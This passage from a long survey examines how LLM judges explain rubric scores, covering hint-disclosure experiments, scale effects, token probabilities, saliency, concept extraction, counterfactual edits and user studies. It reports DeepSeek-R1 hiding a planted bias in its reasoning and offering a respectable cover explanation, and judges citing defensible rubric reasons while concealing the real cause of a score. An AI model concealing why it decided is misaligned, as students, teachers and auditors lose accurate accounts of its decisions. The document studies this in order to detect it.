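Einstein published special relativity in 1905, so a reader can see that the fabricated answer about him is false. The fabricated answer about the essay is harder to detect because paragraph 4 does lack a transition. That answer is false only in claiming that the missing transition led to the score of 3.

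Some details of the experiment may have lowered the disclosure rates. The researchers collected 30,000 follow-up answers, one for every run with a hint, apparently including runs where the expected item was still on the list. If so, DeepSeek-R1 may have disclosed plausible hints in up to 63% of the cases where it had left the item out. For extreme hints, the figure would still be at most 7%.

In the conversations that Hao and colleagues print in full, the model's instructions also said that its reasoning was private and that users couldn't see it without permission. In one of them, DeepSeek-R1 wrote in its reasoning, "I can't reveal that irrational bias," and then planned a more respectable answer. The privacy instruction could encourage such concealment, so the rates of disclosure might be higher without it.

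The position of the hint mattered too. In a case study with DeepSeek-R1, the researchers put a hint to omit Abraham Lincoln from a list of important US presidents in three different places. When the hint was in the user's message, the model's explanation cited the user's request. When it was in the system prompt, where developers normally put instructions, or in the model's reasoning, the explanation cited historical criteria instead. This single example suggests that a student who asks about a score may never be told about an instruction such as the one in iRULER to grade moderately.

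These rates don't predict how often a judge would conceal the cause of a rubric level. The planted hint was a sentence the model could have repeated, while a preference for long essays may not appear anywhere in its reasoning. A judge that leaves out the effect of length may be unable, rather than unwilling, to report it. It can still answer a why-not question with something specific and relevant that has nothing to do with the cause. The contrast between the two hints also suggests that models are least likely to disclose the reasons they should not have had, which are the ones an auditor most wants to find.

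### The numbers on the scale

Some influences come from the scoring format and affect every text. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, had judges score the same answers on the same general criteria and changed only the numerical scale. They tried 13 scales, including 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and odd ranges such as 0.74 to 1.48, and converted every score to a common range:

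Converted score = 100 × (score − minimum) / (maximum − minimum)

For GPT-5-mini, the main judge, 14.2% of converted scores across six sets of tasks differed by more than 10 points from the score for the same answer on the 0 to 5 scale, and 5.7% differed by more than 20. The differences were usually larger where quality was a matter of judgement than where answers could be verified. Switching between ordinary scales also changed the scores. On WritingBench, a set of writing tasks, the average was 89.9 on the 0 to 5 scale and 84.5 on the 0 to 10 scale.

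The largest effects came from ranges with awkward maximums, because the judge often chose a familiar number just below the top:

| Scale | Most frequent score | Share of answers | Converted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 5.0 | 78.9% | 100 |
| 3.7 to 4.7 | 4.6 | 32.9% | 90 |
| 6.2 to 7.2 | 7.0 | 58.5% | 80 |

On the last scale, a 7.0 is only 80% of the way from the minimum to the maximum, though it looks close to full marks. If the judge had explained this score, it might have described a minor weakness in the answer, but the same answer could well have received full marks on another scale.

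The prompt can also list the allowed values, such as 6.2, 6.3 and so on up to 7.2, or state that a fully correct answer deserves the maximum. For each prompt, the table shows how often the score on the 6.2 to 7.2 scale differed by more than 10 points from the score on the 0 to 5 scale. MATH-500 contains mathematics problems, LiveCodeBench contains programming tasks, and Arena-Hard contains open-ended requests.

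| Tasks | Range only | Allowed values listed | Maximum explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 64.8% | 25.4% | 3.2% |
| LiveCodeBench | 93.7% | 81.1% | 28.6% |
| Arena-Hard | 97.1% | 93.7% | 71.6% |

Explaining the maximum helped more than listing the values. Such an explanation resembles a descriptor for the top level, which suggests that a full set of level descriptors would make a judge less sensitive to the numbers, though Kim and colleagues didn't test this. Their judges had no rubric and returned only a number, so the study can't show how often an explanation would mention the scale.

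More capable judges were generally less sensitive to the scale. Between the 0 to 5 and 0.74 to 1.48 scales, scores differed by more than 10 points for 5.3% of answers with Qwen3.7-Plus and 12.7% with GPT-5.4, compared with 99.1% with Llama-3.1-8B. Changing the scale also didn't affect how eight models ranked on MATH-500 and Arena-Hard. The scale may therefore not matter to a company that only wants to know which model is best, but it does matter to a student who needs a 3 to pass, because lowering every score could fail the student without changing anyone's rank.

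### Why a rubric leaves no room for these causes

A rubric-based reason connects something in the text to a level descriptor. When a judge scores an essay's organization, a label such as "remedial class" could be why the essay gets a 3 rather than a 4, even though the writer's class is not part of the criterion. Citing the label would show that the judge hadn't followed the rubric, but the judge can almost always find a weak transition to cite instead.

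Explanations leave out the numerical scale for a different reason. By Lipton's standard, the answer to "Why a 3 rather than a 4?" has to be a difference between the essay and one that would have earned a 4. Both essays would be scored on the same scale, so the scale can't be that difference. The scale might explain why an essay that got 9 out of 10 yesterday got only 4 out of 5 today, but a student who sees a single score has no reason to ask about that.

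A developer could add a field to the judge's output for influences outside the rubric, but Hao and colleagues' results give little reason to expect candid entries, at least about embarrassing influences. The judge also sees only one scale and one version of the essay per request, and models are often poor at predicting how they would respond to a different input. The grading tool's provider is better placed to report such influences because it can run planted-cue tests on many essays and publish the results alongside the scores.

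### Whether a defensible score is enough

One objection to all these tests is that a justification only has to show that the score is defensible under the rubric. A teacher may grade more harshly late in the evening, but nobody expects the comment on an essay to mention the time. On this view, if paragraph 4 lacks a transition and level 4 requires one, a score of 3 is justified, and it doesn't matter what went on inside the model.

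This is a good answer when a student contests the grade itself. An appeals panel can read the essay, apply the rubric and decide whether a 3 is right, without knowing what the judge based it on.

A rubric often allows more than one level for the same answer. The examiners in the mock Thai bar exam gave the same answer scores ranging from 1 to 7, and each could cite the grading regulation. Suppose two students submit essays that could reasonably get either a 3 or a 4. The judge gives a 4 to the student from the honors class and a 3 to the student from the remedial class, with a sound justification each time. An appeals panel that looks at one essay at a time would uphold both scores. If the second student complains of unequal treatment, the justifications can't establish what caused the difference, but swapping the class labels and scoring both essays again could.

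When fixed rules make a decision, a reason that correctly justifies it under those rules is also part of what caused it. In the housing example from Arunkumar V, a rule system denied the family's application, and a language model only explained the denial. An LLM judge, by contrast, reads the rubric as part of its prompt, and nothing forces it to base the level on the rubric alone.

A defensible reason for one score is also not enough to predict the next. Suppose the judge favours long essays, and the student responds to the 3 by adding the missing transition and cutting 80 words of repetition. The new version deserves a 4 under the rubric, but the judge may give it another 3 because it is shorter. If a company trains a chatbot on the same judge's scores, the chatbot learns to write longer answers, and the judge may still praise their detail in its explanations.

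## Explaining the score without asking the judge

A judge's own explanation can leave out what moved the score, so some researchers instead examine the probabilities the model gave each possible score, trace which words those probabilities depend on, or alter the text and see how the score changes. Each method needs some adapting to compare adjacent rubric levels, because none was designed for that.

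### The probabilities behind a score

Before a language model writes a score, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. When a judge writes "3", the tokens "2" and "4" had probabilities too, and some providers return them. The table shows two constructed judgements, both of which produce a 3:

| Judgement | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Margin of 3 over 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
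| Close call | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.04 |
| Clear 3 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.87 |

The written reasons may sound equally sure in both cases, but the two students need different explanations. The student with the close call should learn that the judge almost gave a 4 and that a small improvement may be enough. The explanation for the clear 3 should describe a substantial gap between the essay and level 4. If it mentions only one slightly abrupt transition, something else probably kept the score down.

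A recent example of how to read such probabilities comes from Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*. Their LLM judges rate a response from 1 to 5 against a list of criteria and return only the digit, which then serves as a reward for training another model. The researchers request the five most likely tokens at the position of the digit, discard any that aren't ratings and rescale the rest so that they add up to 1. With p(k) as the probability of rating k, they calculate

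Expected rating E = sum of k × p(k)

Variance = sum of (k − E)² × p(k)

Confidence = 1 / (1 + variance)

The close call has an expected rating of 3.35 and a confidence of 0.70, while the clear 3 has an expected rating of 3.02 and a confidence of 0.93.

A why-not explanation depends on which level came second, and these summaries don't show that. For the earlier essay with good transitions but a confusing order, a best-fit judge might give levels 1 to 4 probabilities of 0.05, 0.42, 0.08 and 0.45. The expected rating of 2.93 is close to level 3, but the second most probable level, after level 4, is level 2. A grading tool should therefore choose the foil from the full set of probabilities.

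Liu and colleagues measured how this confidence affects training. They combined the ratings of GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3.1 and ignored responses on which the two strongly disagreed. Replacing integer ratings with expected ratings weighted by confidence raised the trained model's score on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, from 0.295 to 0.364. In a smaller test, they replaced the confidence formula with the probability of the most likely rating, and the score fell from 0.336 to 0.214, so the way the remaining probability is spread is evidently informative.

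That is indirect evidence for explanations, because a better reward doesn't prove that a judge with a small margin was close to a different decision. A judge can also be highly confident and obviously wrong. In one of their cases, the rubric required the response to state clearly that nobody should override a child's refusal to donate bone marrow. It argued the opposite, yet GPT-4o-mini's expected rating was 4.99, so nearly all its probability was on 5. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash gave the same response 1.96.

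### When the probabilities are uninformative or missing

Some judges give almost every verdict a probability close to 1. In *VERDI* (Qi, Dantsev and Sun, 2026), GPT-4.1-mini checked claims against source documents and returned its analysis and verdict in JSON. On three public datasets, at least 99.4% of the verdicts had a probability above 0.999. These probabilities scored 0.37, 0.52 and 0.51 on separating correct verdicts from incorrect ones, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. On the researchers' own company data, the same measure ranged from 0.60 to 0.995 across seven rubrics, so the problem depends on the task.

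Qi and colleagues associate the extreme probabilities with JSON output. The judges in the training study also returned JSON, but their probabilities were useful. One difference is that they wrote no reasons. After a judge has written several sentences arguing that a claim lacks support, it is almost certain to answer "no", even if it could as easily have argued the opposite. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) similarly attributes overconfident token probabilities to reading them after the model has committed to an answer format.

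A developer who wants informative margins could therefore have the judge write the score before its reasons, or send a separate request for the score alone. But asking for reasons can change the verdict, so the margins from a score-only request may describe a slightly different judge from the one that graded the essay.

iRULER's output has no score digit to examine, because its judge writes "true" or "false" for each level, starting at the top. One could still reconstruct the probabilities. Suppose "true" has a probability of 0.44 at level 4 and, after the judge has written "false" there, 0.86 at level 3. The probability of a 3 is then 0.56 × 0.86, or about 0.48, as in the close call. However, the judge writes its reason for rejecting level 4 between the two decisions, and a different reason could have produced a different probability at level 3.

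Many providers don't return token probabilities. According to Qi and colleagues, Anthropic's Claude models didn't return them as of March 2026, and OpenAI's reasoning models omitted them when reasoning was switched on. Liu and colleagues couldn't get them from Gemini, and DeepSeek-V3.1 stopped returning them before the project ended.

A developer can instead score the essay several times and count how often each level appears. *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (2026) makes five requests and uses the share of scores that match the majority as the confidence. With the probabilities in the constructed example, all five requests would return a 3 about 66% of the time for the clear 3 and about 3% of the time for the close call. Five requests are therefore usually enough to distinguish the two, but not to measure the margin precisely. The method also requires some randomness in the output, because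 at temperature 0, the setting iRULER uses, a close call can return the same 3 every time.

The remaining option is to ask the judge how sure it is. *MADRAG* (2026), a system for scoring essays on several criteria, does this with GPT-5, which doesn't return token probabilities. This again relies on the judge's own account, but stated confidence is not always worse than token probabilities. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good* compared the two for a judge choosing the better response in each of 490 pairs. The judge's stated probabilities differed from the actual win rates by 0.12 on average, and its token probabilities differed by 0.27.

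### Matching the probabilities to human ratings

*LLM-RUBRIC* (Hashemi, Eisner and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier method that corrects a judge's probabilities to predict which answers human annotators would choose. The researchers wrote nine questions about conversations between a user and an IT help assistant. Eight cover features such as naturalness, citations and conciseness, and the ninth asks how satisfied the user would be overall. Most have answers from 1 to 4, each with a stated meaning.

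GPT-3.5 answers every question in a separate request, and the method records the probability of every possible answer. A small neural network then converts all these numbers into a new set of probabilities for each question. Some of the network's weights apply to everyone and others to one annotator, because people use the same scale differently. The network learned from 741 ratings of 250 synthetic conversations by 24 annotators. The table shows how well several methods predicted overall satisfaction in 223 real conversations:

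| Prediction | Typical error, in points | Correlation with annotators |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5's most likely answer | 1.19 | 0.11 |
| Average of GPT-3.5's answers, weighted by probability | 0.90 | 0.14 |
| Network using only the question on satisfaction | 0.78 | 0.21 |
| Network using all nine questions | 0.42 | 0.35 |

Always predicting the average rating would give an error of 0.82, so GPT-3.5's own answers were a less accurate measure of satisfaction than a constant guess. The full network did much better. Its probabilities were also well calibrated on synthetic conversations. When it gave a rating a probability of 0.44, annotators chose that rating about 44% of the time.

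This correction changes what the margin means. A raw probability of 0.44 for level 4 shows how close the judge came to writing a 4. After the correction, 0.44 means a particular teacher would give such an essay a 4 in about 44% of cases. The corrected figure is more useful to a student deciding whether to contest the grade, but it doesn't explain why the judge gave a 3.

The full network also mixes the criteria. When Hashemi and colleagues removed the question about whether the assistant gave citations, the correlation for overall satisfaction fell from 0.35 to 0.08. If a similar network adjusted an essay's level for organization, the judge's answers on grammar might determine whether the essay gets a 3 or a 4, and an explanation based on the organization descriptors would omit this. Using only the probabilities for one criterion would avoid the problem, but the table suggests the predictions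 would be less accurate.

To apply the method to a rubric, a school would need teachers' ratings for a few hundred essays on each criterion. It should also use the predicted probability of each level instead of averaging the levels. Averaging assumes that the levels are equally far apart, which Hashemi and colleagues note isn't always appropriate.

### Which words favour a 3 over a 4

Probabilities show how close the essay came to a 4, but not which parts mattered. Saliency methods address this by giving each input token a number for its influence on the output. In *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, Yin and Neubig (2022) adapted three such methods to explain why a model produced one output rather than a specific alternative, called the foil.

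One of their examples is the sentence "Can you stop the dog from", which the language model GPT-2 completes with "barking". Ordinary saliency methods often give the most weight to the last word, "from". That word explains the "-ing" ending, but "walking" has the same ending. The word "dog" best explains why the model predicted "barking" rather than "crying", and "stop" best explains why it predicted "barking" rather than "walking". This fits Lipton's requirement that an explanation cite a difference between the fact and the foil.

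Two of the methods use gradients. A gradient measures how quickly an output changes when the input changes slightly. For a judge that chose level 3 over level 4, the gradient for token xᵢ is

g(xᵢ) = ∇ₓᵢ [q("3" | x) − q("4" | x)]

Here x is the whole input, including the essay and the rubric, and q is the model's raw value for a token before conversion to a probability. Words that raise q equally for "3" and "4", such as an instruction to return a digit, cancel out. The model represents each token as a list of numbers, so the gradient for each token is also a list. Adding up the absolute values in that list gives the size of the token's influence. Multiplying each number in the list by the token's corresponding number and adding up the results also gives the direction, with a positive total for tokens that favour the 3.

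The third method erases part of the input and measures how the difference between the two values changes:

Influence toward 3 = [q("3") − q("4")] with the token − [q("3") − q("4")] without it

The difference between the raw values equals the logarithm of p(3) / p(4), so anyone with access to the two probabilities can calculate it. For an essay, it makes more sense to delete whole sentences than single tokens. The figures below are constructed for the essay about school starting times:

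| Sentence deleted | p(3) | p(4) | log of p(3) / p(4) | Influence toward 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.09 | |
| The district owns only twelve buses. | 0.36 | 0.56 | −0.44 | +0.53 |
| The main reason for a later start is sleep. | 0.52 | 0.39 | 0.29 | −0.20 |

The sentence about the buses counted against a 4, and the sentence about sleep counted in its favour. The result for the buses sentence is consistent with a missing transition before it, but the judge might equally have treated the sentence as off topic. A why-not explanation often cites something missing from the text, which saliency can't mark. For a missing transition, it can at most mark the sentence that should have had one.

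Yin and Neubig tested whether their methods find the right evidence by using pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical feature. In "Many teenagers were helping themselves", for example, "teenagers" makes "themselves" right and "herself" wrong. For GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, the contrastive versions of the methods generally ranked such words higher than the ordinary versions, which did not always do better than random numbers. The contrast usually helped more when the deciding word was farther from the prediction. That is encouraging for essays, where the evidence may be hundreds of words away from the score. But the test used single short sentences with known answers, and no rule identifies the words in an essay that should decide between a 3 and a 4.

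Another experiment tested whether the explanations help people predict the model. Ten graduate students in machine learning saw an unfinished sentence and two possible next words, and guessed which word GPT-2 had rated as more likely. Each student judged 40 sentences for each of ten word pairs, for a total of 4,000 guesses. GPT-2 was right in half of the sentences, so knowing the correct word was not enough to predict its choice.

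| Explanation shown | Correct guesses | Correct guesses when GPT-2 was wrong | Rated useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4% | 48.3% | |
| Gradient with direction, ordinary | 64.0% | 49.8% | 62.1% |
| Gradient with direction, contrastive | 65.6% | 52.3% | 63.9% |
| Erasure, ordinary | 63.1% | 47.3% | 46.5% |
| Erasure, contrastive | 64.6% | 52.3% | 64.9% |

Yin and Neubig report that the contrastive versions led to significantly more correct guesses than the ordinary ones, but the difference was only about 1.5 percentage points. When GPT-2 was wrong, the students guessed barely better than chance even with the best version. For erasure, the contrast improved the usefulness ratings far more than the guesses, so people's impressions are a poor measure of what they learned.

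To use saliency for rubric levels, a developer would compare the values of "3" and "4" where the judge writes its score and add up the influence of the tokens in each sentence. The score should again come before the reasons, because otherwise the most influential words may be in the judge's own reasons instead of the essay. Calculating gradients requires access to the model's weights. A developer who has only the token probabilities can delete sentences instead, but this takes one extra request per sentence and can damage the rest of the essay, for example when a later sentence refers back to the deleted one.

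### Concepts behind one decision

A list of influential words is hard to use as feedback. Gajcin, Miehling and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations*, describe a method called CLoVE that turns such words into broader concepts. They applied it to judges that classify prompts as harmful or harmless. In one of their examples, a judge wrongly marked the question "How do I cut off the heads of some fish I am cooking?" as harmful. CLoVE works in four steps:

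1. A separate language model argues for each possible verdict and condenses the arguments into short concepts. Here it proposes "cutting off heads" and "distressing imagery" for harmful, and "culinary context" and "genuine inquiry" for harmless.
2. A word-based method called LIME finds the words that pushed the judge toward each verdict: "cut off" for harmful, and "fish" and "cooking" for harmless.
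3. Another model call checks each concept against these words and discards any concept they don't support.
4. The remaining concepts form the explanation: harmful because of cutting off heads and distressing imagery, despite the culinary context and genuine inquiry.

The definition covers any number of verdicts. With four rubric levels, the explanation would list the concepts that support level 3 after "because" and those that support levels 1, 2 and 4 after "despite". It might read "level 3 because of an unexplained objection, despite good links between the other paragraphs". The "despite" part only partly answers the student's question, because it lists what the essay has in common with a 4 but not what the essay lacks.

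The procedure doesn't test the paper's claim that its concepts are causally sufficient to change the verdict. A language model checks only whether the influential words support the concept. For example, "cut off" supports "distressing imagery", but the judge may have responded to the phrase without any such concept. Testing the concept would require removing the distressing imagery from the question and seeing whether the verdict changes.

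LIME suits harmful prompts better than essays, because a single word can make a prompt look dangerous. An essay's organization depends on how its sentences fit together, and deleting individual words mostly creates grammar errors. A version for rubrics would have to delete or reorder sentences and paragraphs. It could also use the requirements in the level descriptors as its list of concepts, which would keep the explanation in the rubric's terms but exclude any cause outside the rubric. CLoVE already has this weakness to some degree, because a model generating arguments for a 3 in organization is unlikely to include "the essay is short", and no particular word would support that concept.

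### From single decisions to a policy

A second method by Gajcin and colleagues, GloVE, combines many of these explanations into a set of rules for the judge as a whole. It puts every concept into a network, grouped by the verdict it supports, and connects concepts from the same explanation. It then repeatedly finds concepts with similar meanings and has a language model propose common labels for them. The program FactReasoner picks the label that covers the most concepts. For example, "Term 'choke' used" and similar concepts might become "violent terminology". The result is a list of rules such as "harmful if violent terminology, despite sports context".

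Fidelity is the share of texts for which the rules give the same verdict as the judge. The researchers tested GloVE on two judges, Granite Guardian and Llama Guard, and compared it with GELPE, an existing method that builds a decision tree from influential words.

| Dataset | Granite Guardian: GloVE / GELPE | Llama Guard: GloVE / GELPE |
|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm | 0.88 / 0.61 | 0.93 / 0.97 |
| BeaverTails | 0.71 / 0.71 | 0.73 / 0.73 |
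| HarmBench | 0.98 / 0.34 | 0.97 / 0.99 |
| OpenAIMod | 0.83 / 0.71 | 0.57 / 0.68 |
| SafeRLHF | 0.84 / 0.56 | 0.70 / 0.61 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 0.95 / 0.22 | 0.97 / 0.99 |
| XSTest | 0.74 / 0.52 | 0.60 / 0.63 |

GloVE was clearly better than GELPE for Granite Guardian, but for Llama Guard it was better on only one of the seven datasets. The highest figures, on HarmBench and SimpleSafetyTests, are the least informative because those datasets consist of harmful requests, so a single rule that marked everything as harmful could match the judge almost every time. On XSTest, which mixes harmful prompts with harmless ones that sound dangerous, the rules matched Llama Guard on only 60% of prompts. Results also varied between runs. GloVE's fidelity to Granite Guardian on OpenAIMod was 0.83 in this comparison and 0.74 in another experiment in the same paper.

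Gajcin et al. ran a test with 18 of their colleagues. One group saw rules from GloVE, the other saw rules from GELPE, and both then predicted the judge's verdict on ten prompts from XSTest. The GloVE group was right 60% of the time and the GELPE group 58%, which was not a significant difference. Gajcin et al. acknowledge that participants struggled to understand the rules.

For a rubric judge, a single fidelity figure could hide the rules' failure to distinguish adjacent levels. Rules that separate disorganized essays from excellent ones might match many of the judge's scores and still choose almost at random between 3 and 4. A developer should therefore measure fidelity separately on essays the judge scored at one of two adjacent levels. If the rules passed that test, a teacher could compare them with the rubric to see where the judge departs from it.

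### Editing one attribute at a time

The last of these methods needs only the judge's scores. *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations* (Jiang, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) introduced it for reward models, which give each response a number and are used mainly to train chatbots. These numbers have no level descriptors and are meaningful only in comparison, where the higher number marks the preferred response.

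To explain such a preference, the researchers use a list of 15 attributes, including clarity, coherence, correctness, harmlessness and verbosity. For each attribute, GPT-4o finds the relevant words in a response and rewrites the response around them, making the preferred response worse in that respect and the rejected response better. The reward model scores every new version against the other original response. The edit is a counterfactual if the preference flips and a semifactual if it stays the same. A semifactual can show, for example, that the model would still have preferred a response if it had been less clear.

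Because GPT-4o writes the edits and the reward model only scores them, the method doesn't depend on a model's ability to predict its own behaviour. Its success still varies. The table shows how often at least one worsened version of the preferred response and at least one improved version of the rejected response each flipped the preference. The averages cover three small reward models and 150 comparisons per dataset.

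| Dataset | Edits by attribute | 15 edits without named attributes |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless replies | 69% | 22% |
| Helpful replies | 80% | 21% |
| HelpSteer2 (longer replies) | 33% | 4% |

Part of the advantage comes from the instruction to push each response in the direction that could reverse the preference. The general edits were made without that instruction.

The edits can reveal different reasons behind the same choice. In one comparison, two reward models, v1 and v2, both preferred a reply that refused to give out private information about a phone number. Model v1 changed its preference when the refusal became less assertive or less relevant. Model v2 kept its preference after those edits but changed it when the reply became less sensitive to privacy. Anyone who saw only the original choice would have assumed that both preferences depended on privacy. In a different comparison,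 v2 gave a reply about betting on dog fights a higher reward when it became disrespectful to the user. A list of good reasons for the original choice would not have shown this fault.

Jiang and colleagues also calculate a preference flip rate for each attribute, the share of comparisons in which editing that attribute reverses the choice. On the harmless replies, v2 was especially sensitive to edits that made the preferred reply more harmful. It was the only one of the three models trained on that dataset, so this result supports the method.

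A rubric judge scores one essay at a time, so the boundary between levels would replace the rejected response. The requirements in the descriptors would replace some of the 15 attributes, but others, such as length and vocabulary, should stay to detect influences outside the rubric. Edits that raise the essay to a 4 would answer the student's question, and edits that lower it to a 2 would show what kept it above that level. Semifactuals could also be useful feedback. A student who suspects that plain vocabulary caused the 3 could learn that the essay would have got a 3 even with more sophisticated words.

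Because the list of attributes doesn't come from the judge, this approach can reveal a cause the judge never mentioned, if that cause is on the list. GPT-4o may also change more than one attribute at once, for instance by making the essay longer when it adds a transition. For essays well below the boundary, perhaps no single edit would raise the level.

### Access and the rubric's own terms

The methods require different degrees of access to the judge, and their results fall short of a complete why-not explanation in different ways:

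| Method | Access to the judge | Result for "3 rather than 4" | Still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score probabilities | Token probabilities, or repeated scores | How close level 4 came | Any reason |
| Gradient saliency | Model weights | Words that favoured the 3 | What those words did wrong |
| Deleting sentences | Token probabilities | Sentences that favoured the 3 | Defects of omission |
| CLoVE | Verdicts for many altered texts | Concepts for and against each level | Proof that a concept changes the level |
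| Editing attributes | Scores for edited texts | Edits that do or don't produce a 4 | Causes outside the list |

A provider that uses a closed model is limited mainly to scoring the text repeatedly and scoring edited versions of it. All five methods can be used with an open model, but the explanations apply only to that model. If an open judge also gave the essay a 3, its gradients wouldn't explain Claude's score, because the two models may have reached the same level for different reasons.

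None of the outputs refers to a level descriptor unless someone adds the connection. A tool might find that deleting the sentence about the buses raises the probability of a score of 4, then prompt a language model to restate this in the rubric's terms. The model would probably write that paragraph 4 lacks a transition. That would sound like a measured result, but the measurement fits equally well with an objection that is too brief or off topic. To find out which problem lowered the score, the tool would have to test a separate edit for each one and report which rubric requirement, once met, raised the score.

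## Whether why and why-not explanations help people understand a system

An explanation may improve a reader's understanding of the score, or only increase their confidence in it. The student who wrote the essay on school starting times could correctly name the missing transition and still be unable to predict the score of the next draft. The teacher who has to approve the grade could trust the tool more after reading its reasons but be no better at spotting its mistakes.

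### Understanding, prediction, error detection and trust

Researchers measure at least four outcomes, and they sometimes use "understanding" for several of them at once. For a rubric score, the tests might look like this:

| Outcome | Question to the reader | Successful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding a decision | What kept this essay from a 4? | Names what actually lowered the score |
| Predicting the next decision | What will the judge give this revised essay? | Matches the judge's score, even if that score is wrong |
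| Noticing a wrong decision | Do you accept this 3? | Accepts correct levels and rejects wrong ones |
| Trust | How much do you trust this judge, from 1 to 5? | Depends on how reliable the judge is |

Human-computer interaction researchers call the first two outcomes together intelligibility. To test whether someone has understood a decision, a researcher has to know what caused the decision, which is easy for a program with a few written rules but hard for an LLM judge. A prediction test avoids this problem because the researcher only has to run the judge on a new essay and compare its score with the reader's guess.

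Mueller and colleagues recommend combining prediction tasks with interviews to study people's mental models, or their ideas about how a system works. The interviews help because people can predict well for the wrong reason. A teacher who guesses the level each essay deserves will usually match a good judge without knowing how it works. The most informative test cases are therefore the ones the judge gets wrong.

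A test of whether people notice wrong decisions must also include correct ones, because someone who rejects every score would catch every mistake. Researchers call it over-reliance when people accept wrong outputs. Trust differs from the other three outcomes because more of it isn't always better. If a judge is wrong half the time, an explanation that raises trust from 2 to 4 is harmful.

### Why and why not in a simple system

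The best-known experiment on these question types is reported in *Why and why not explanations improve the intelligibility of context-aware intelligent systems* (Lim, Dey and Avrahami, 2009). The researchers showed more than 200 participants examples of a simple rule-based system's behaviour. Each group saw the examples with one type of explanation (why, why-not, how-to or what-if) or with none. The researchers then tested how well participants understood the system.

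"Why" explanations improved participants' understanding of the system and strengthened their feelings of trust. Participants who saw "why-not" explanations understood the system less well than those who saw "why" explanations, but still performed adequately.

One possible reason is that the two types reveal different amounts of a rule. In Herbold and colleagues' smart home, a why explanation gives all the conditions for the air conditioning, so the resident can predict that it will start whenever they hold. A why-not explanation might be that the fan stayed off because the room wasn't warm enough. This lets the resident predict some cases in which the fan will stay off, but not when it will start, because someone must also be in the room.

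Why-not explanations may compare better with why explanations when the rubric is cumulative, because the student can already read the rules in the level descriptors. Once an explanation names the unmet requirement, the student can look up the others there.

A more important difference is that explanations of a rule-based system can come straight from its rules, so anyone who learns them learns something true about the system. A student who studies an LLM judge's explanations may learn only what the model tends to write about level 3 essays. The student also has to consider a whole essay instead of a few inputs, and the judge may score the same essay differently tomorrow. The 2009 results are best read as evidence of what people can gain from true explanations of a simple system.

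### Predicting a model's answer from its explanation

In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) ran a prediction test with explanations that may be unfaithful. They used yes-or-no questions that require some background knowledge, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. Participants saw a question, GPT-4's answer and an altered version of the question, then predicted GPT-4's answer to the altered version. In a second phase, they also saw GPT-4's explanation of its original answer. Hong and Roth told participants to predict the model's answer, not to give their own.

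The 28 volunteers worked on 50 questions, each with seven altered versions. Language models wrote three of the versions freely, and each of the other four made a specific kind of change, such as turning "Do all birds fly?" into "Do some birds fly?" The table shows how often people predicted GPT-4's answer correctly.

| Altered question | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% |
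| Written by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% |
| Written by Llama-3.3 | 58% | 58% |
| Assumption reversed | 36% | 40% |
| Background facts added | 76% | 82% |
| Key term replaced | 76% | 80% |
| Quantifier changed | 82% | 84% |
| All versions | 61.4% | 63.4% |

Hong and Roth's human results hardly support their conclusion that explanations consistently improve predictions. Overall, people made about 15 more correct predictions out of 700 with explanations, a difference that could easily be chance. Two of the seven versions showed no gain, and on questions with a reversed assumption, people did worse than a coin toss even with the explanation.

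The participants' average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a scale from 1 to 5, even though their predictions barely improved. Some of the increase in confidence may have come from seeing the same items a second time, since the phase with explanations always came last. A student in this position would feel sure of getting a 4 and often be wrong.

The researchers also had two LLMs make the same kind of prediction. Explanations raised the weaker model's accuracy by about 30 percentage points on average and the stronger model's by about 15. These averages cover explanations by three models, while the people saw only GPT-4's, so the LLMs' results aren't directly comparable with the people's. The LLMs could also decline to predict, and part of their gain may come from declining less often.

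On the items people had judged, the LLM's predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time, both with and without explanations. Random yes-or-no guesses would match about 50% of the time. A developer who tests explanations on simulated readers could therefore greatly overestimate how much the explanations help real readers.

The LLMs gained about as much from reasoning that led to the answer as from a justification written afterwards. For the weaker model, the gains were 30.2 and 31.5 points, respectively. Whether the reasons come before or after the score affects what an explanation can reveal about what caused the score, but neither order was clearly more useful on this test.

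Participants also wrote down how they had made each prediction. Explanations helped when they contained a criterion that applied to the new question. For example, one participant used a remark about free school lunches for eligible students to predict GPT-4's answer about how many students are guaranteed lunch. Explanations helped little when the new question changed a condition they hadn't covered, and sometimes they made predictions worse. One participant read an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and concluded from it that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous. Hong and Roth give this as an example of a persuasive detail that didn't determine the model's answer.

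These cases suggest that a why-not explanation helps with prediction if it states a rule the student can apply to the next draft, such as "Level 4 requires a transition between each paragraph and the one before it", rather than a vague comment like "the ideas could connect better". But even a clear rule helps only if the judge scores by it. The small gains also match the results for explanations that don't come from the model itself, such as the contrastive saliency Yin and Neubig tested on graduate students.

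### Confidence from an explanation of something else

If explanations make readers more confident but not more accurate, the cause could be the explanations' content or the mere presence of fluent text. A placebo explanation, which looks real but contains no information about the decision, can distinguish these causes.

In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) used placebos in an experiment on forecasts of a French household's weekly electricity consumption. A conventional forecasting program made the predictions, and a method called SHAP calculated how much each input contributed to them. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 then turned these numbers into plain-English explanations.

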